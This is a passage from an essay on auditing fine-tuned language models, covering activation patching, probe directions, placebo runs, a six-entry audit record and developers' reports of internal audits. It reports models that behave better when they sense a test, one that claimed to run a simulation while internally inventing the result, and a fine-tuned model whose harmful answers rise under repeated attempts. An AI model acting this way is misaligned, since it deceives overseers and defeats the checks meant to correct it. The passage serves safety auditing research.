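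The auditor now knows that the probe's direction and the chance of compliance both changed, but not whether one caused the other. To test this, the auditor replaces the part of the insurance model's activations along the base model's probe direction with the corresponding part from the base model. The log-odds of refusing rise from 4.6 to 6.3, which recovers about three-quarters of the drop from the base model's 6.9. The same replacement along random directions changes the log-odds by less than 0.1. Inserting the insurance model's values into the base model lowers its log-odds from 6.9 to 5.2.

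Together these results are good evidence that the model uses the direction. If random directions had worked as well, the effect would have come from disturbing the activations in general. If no replacement had an effect, the model might not use the direction, or other components might compensate for the change, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one.

The effect of an intervention also depends on where it is made. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ciaperoni and colleagues copied activations at layer 22 of 24, where ordinary CKA was lowest. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model reduced the base model's rate of urgent-care recommendations from 29.0% to 10.8%, the same rate as the model trained on bad advice. Copying base activations into the fine-tuned model at layer 3 produced no recovery. They conclude that layer 22 is causally involved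 in the change.

However, only two layers follow layer 22, so a patch there carries over nearly everything the model has computed by that point, whichever layer the change began in. The paper rejects the last layer as a patching site for essentially this reason. The patch also lowered the placebo model's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the base model's 29.0%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that the change is present in the activations by layer 22, but training may have introduced it in an earlier layer.

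Even if the intervention succeeds, the auditor's explanation may fit only this one model, because the auditor chose several checks after seeing earlier results. The last check is therefore a prediction about fine-tuned models that nobody has examined yet. The invented auditor predicts that models on which the base model's probe loses more accuracy will also show larger increases in harmful answers over 100 replies.

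Across 12 other fine-tuned versions, the correlation is 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.81. That interval is too wide to show whether the probe is useful as a general warning sign. The finding about the insurance model is based on that model's own replies and on the intervention, so it doesn't depend on this correlation.

Other cases will remain undecided. Suppose the drop in probe accuracy were repeatable and specific to the insurance training, but sampling found no extra harmful answers and the intervention had no effect. The model might have changed in a way that never affects its answers, or that affects them only on inputs nobody tried. The auditor could not justify calling the result either a false alarm or a hidden danger. The audit should record it as unexplained and name the test most likely to settle it.

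### A record with six entries

An audit record should keep different kinds of change separate, so that a later reader can see which of them the auditor actually measured. This is the record for the invented case:

| Entry | Result | Inputs | Reliability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Relative change of 0.010 | None | 0.009 to 0.011 across four training runs | Both sets of weights |
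| Geometry | Activation difference of 0.22, and 0.21 in the placebo with equal weight change | 500 harmful requests, layer 20 | 0.20 to 0.24 across runs and new requests | Activations |
| Readable information | Base model's probe falls from 95% to 81%, refitted probe at 94% | 1,000 labelled requests, layer 20 | 79% to 83% for the base model's probe | Activations and labels |
| Causal use | Restoring one direction recovers 1.7 of the 2.3 lost in log-odds | 500 harmful requests, layer 20 | 1.5 to 1.9 across four training runs | Ability to change activations |
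| Output probabilities | KL of 0.007 nats, complying openings up from 0.1% to 1.0% | 500 harmful requests, first token | 0.8% to 1.2% for complying openings across four runs | Next-token probabilities |
| Behaviour | Refusals from 470 to 468, but harmful answers over 100 replies up from 8% to 55% of requests | 500 harmful requests for refusals, 462 for repeated sampling | −1.9 to +1.1 points for the change in refusal rate | Text only |

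The record should also state which claim each result supports. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity depends on the claim as well as the measurement, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. They distinguish a criterion, which we can measure directly, from a construct, which we have to infer. "The model refuses 468 of these 500 requests" is a claim about a criterion, while "The model's refusal behaviour is intact" is a claim about a construct and needs the convergent and discriminant evidence that the seven checks provide.

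The broader claim also requires what Salaudeen and colleagues call content validity and external validity. Content validity means that the requests cover the relevant kinds of harm. External validity means that the result also holds under real conditions of use. The result for the insurance model didn't hold when users could try repeatedly.

Ciaperoni and colleagues give their own example of a record, called a transition report. It covers the drop in urgent-care recommendations, the CKA result, the placebo, the interventions and a possible remedy, and labels each finding as correlational or causal. It also lists when the change began as an open question, because they didn't examine intermediate versions. The report omits weight change and output divergence, so a reader can't check whether the placebo and the model trained on bad advice changed by similar amounts.

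Many auditors won't be able to fill in every row. Without access to a model's internals, they can still match prompts, repeat tests and measure behaviour. They can also compare a placebo model if the developer supplies one. They can't measure geometry or patch activations, and should mark those rows as not measured because a blank row might look like a finding of no change.

### One summary score or separate entries

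A single score has advantages. A developer may have dozens of versions to compare, too many to audit each one's internals in full. *Diff Mining* describes some existing methods for comparing models as computationally prohibitive. A single score also makes trends easy to follow, and a formula fixed in advance leaves less room to emphasise whichever result looks best. Averaging several noisy measures of the same trait gives a more reliable estimate than any one of them.

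Separate entries have a statistical cost as well. If an auditor raises an alarm whenever any of six independent entries crosses a limit, and each has a 5% chance of doing so when nothing is wrong, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

An average is easy to interpret only if its parts measure roughly the same thing. Suppose one model scores 8 out of 10 for concern on two entries, readable information and causal use, and 1 on the other four. Its average is 3.3, the same as a model that scores 3.3 on all six. The first model needs an investigation into a specific internal change, while the second may just have been trained for longer. Weighting the six entries differently could also rank either model above the other.

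Real comparisons between versions show the same loss of information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests before release, describes its safety results as broadly comparable to its predecessor's. But in longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who saw only the overall comparison wouldn't know which safeguards needed work.

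A release decision has to combine the evidence, but not necessarily by averaging it. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, and demanding stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater. Developers, outside auditors and other affected parties would then review the evidence together and publish their decision with the reasons for it. They could accept the claim, accept it with safeguards and a date for re-evaluation, or ask for more evidence.

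They also warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to a bad decision if the threshold doesn't fit the use. A 1% chance of a harmful opening may be tolerable if each customer gets one reply, but not if an attacker can try thousands of times. The insurance model might qualify for the middle outcome, with a filter on its answers and a limit on repeated attempts.

It is probably best to screen many versions with a summary score, which takes little effort, and to record separate entries for any version that the screening flags or that the developer plans to release. The developer can then use the entries to make a decision under a rule written in advance, with limits strict enough to keep false alarms manageable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure, with eight separate claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings and an overall assessment of the risk.

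### How far current practice goes

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The team took a sparse autoencoder trained on one version of the model, confirmed that it worked about equally well on other versions, and used it to compare an early version from the later stages of training with the final model.

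Features for fake or fictional content were among those that increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Of the two control sets, ordinary documents showed little change in features, while random chat questions showed large changes, mostly related to formatting.

A comparison of output probabilities supported the same conclusion. Anthropic used essentially the same formula as contrastive decoding to amplify the differences between models, and the amplified model's outputs more often included statements that it was in a test. Because one method uses activations and the other uses outputs, their agreement is convergent evidence that training had made the model more aware of being evaluated.

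On 100 of the tempting scenarios, the final model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to this awareness, misbehaviour rose to as much as 8% or 9%, although many directions had little or no effect. Suppressing ten random features of equal strength caused no misbehaviour. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero throughout. Within the earlier version of the model, the features predicted only weakly which responses would be misaligned, so they explain a small part of the behaviour.

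This covers several of the seven checks, but the card's section on internals describes neither a placebo training run nor repeated training with new seeds. Both would be very expensive for a frontier model. Without them, it's hard to tell whether the growth in awareness came from particular training data or would follow from any further training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives much stronger evidence about the model's behaviour than about its internals. It reports about 4,100 automated investigations per model and an overall score for misaligned behaviour, on which Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. To study internals, Anthropic translated activations into ordinary language. In one example, the model's output stated that it had run a simulation, but the translated activations indicated that it had made up the result.

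Most of the transcripts in this analysis came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning. They can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or whether it is more common than in the previous model. The behavioural scores came mainly from the final version, so some differences between the internal and behavioural results might be due to changes between versions.

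By November 2026, Anthropic was also comparing models on a numerical score based on internals. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the six-entry record, the percentages would belong under readable information, and the entry for causal use would need an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

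These comparisons don't include weight change or geometry, and outside evaluators may have too little access to add them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before its release. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model through an interface that showed its reasoning. With that kind of access, an outside auditor could test behaviour directly but would depend on the developer for any measurements of weights or activations.
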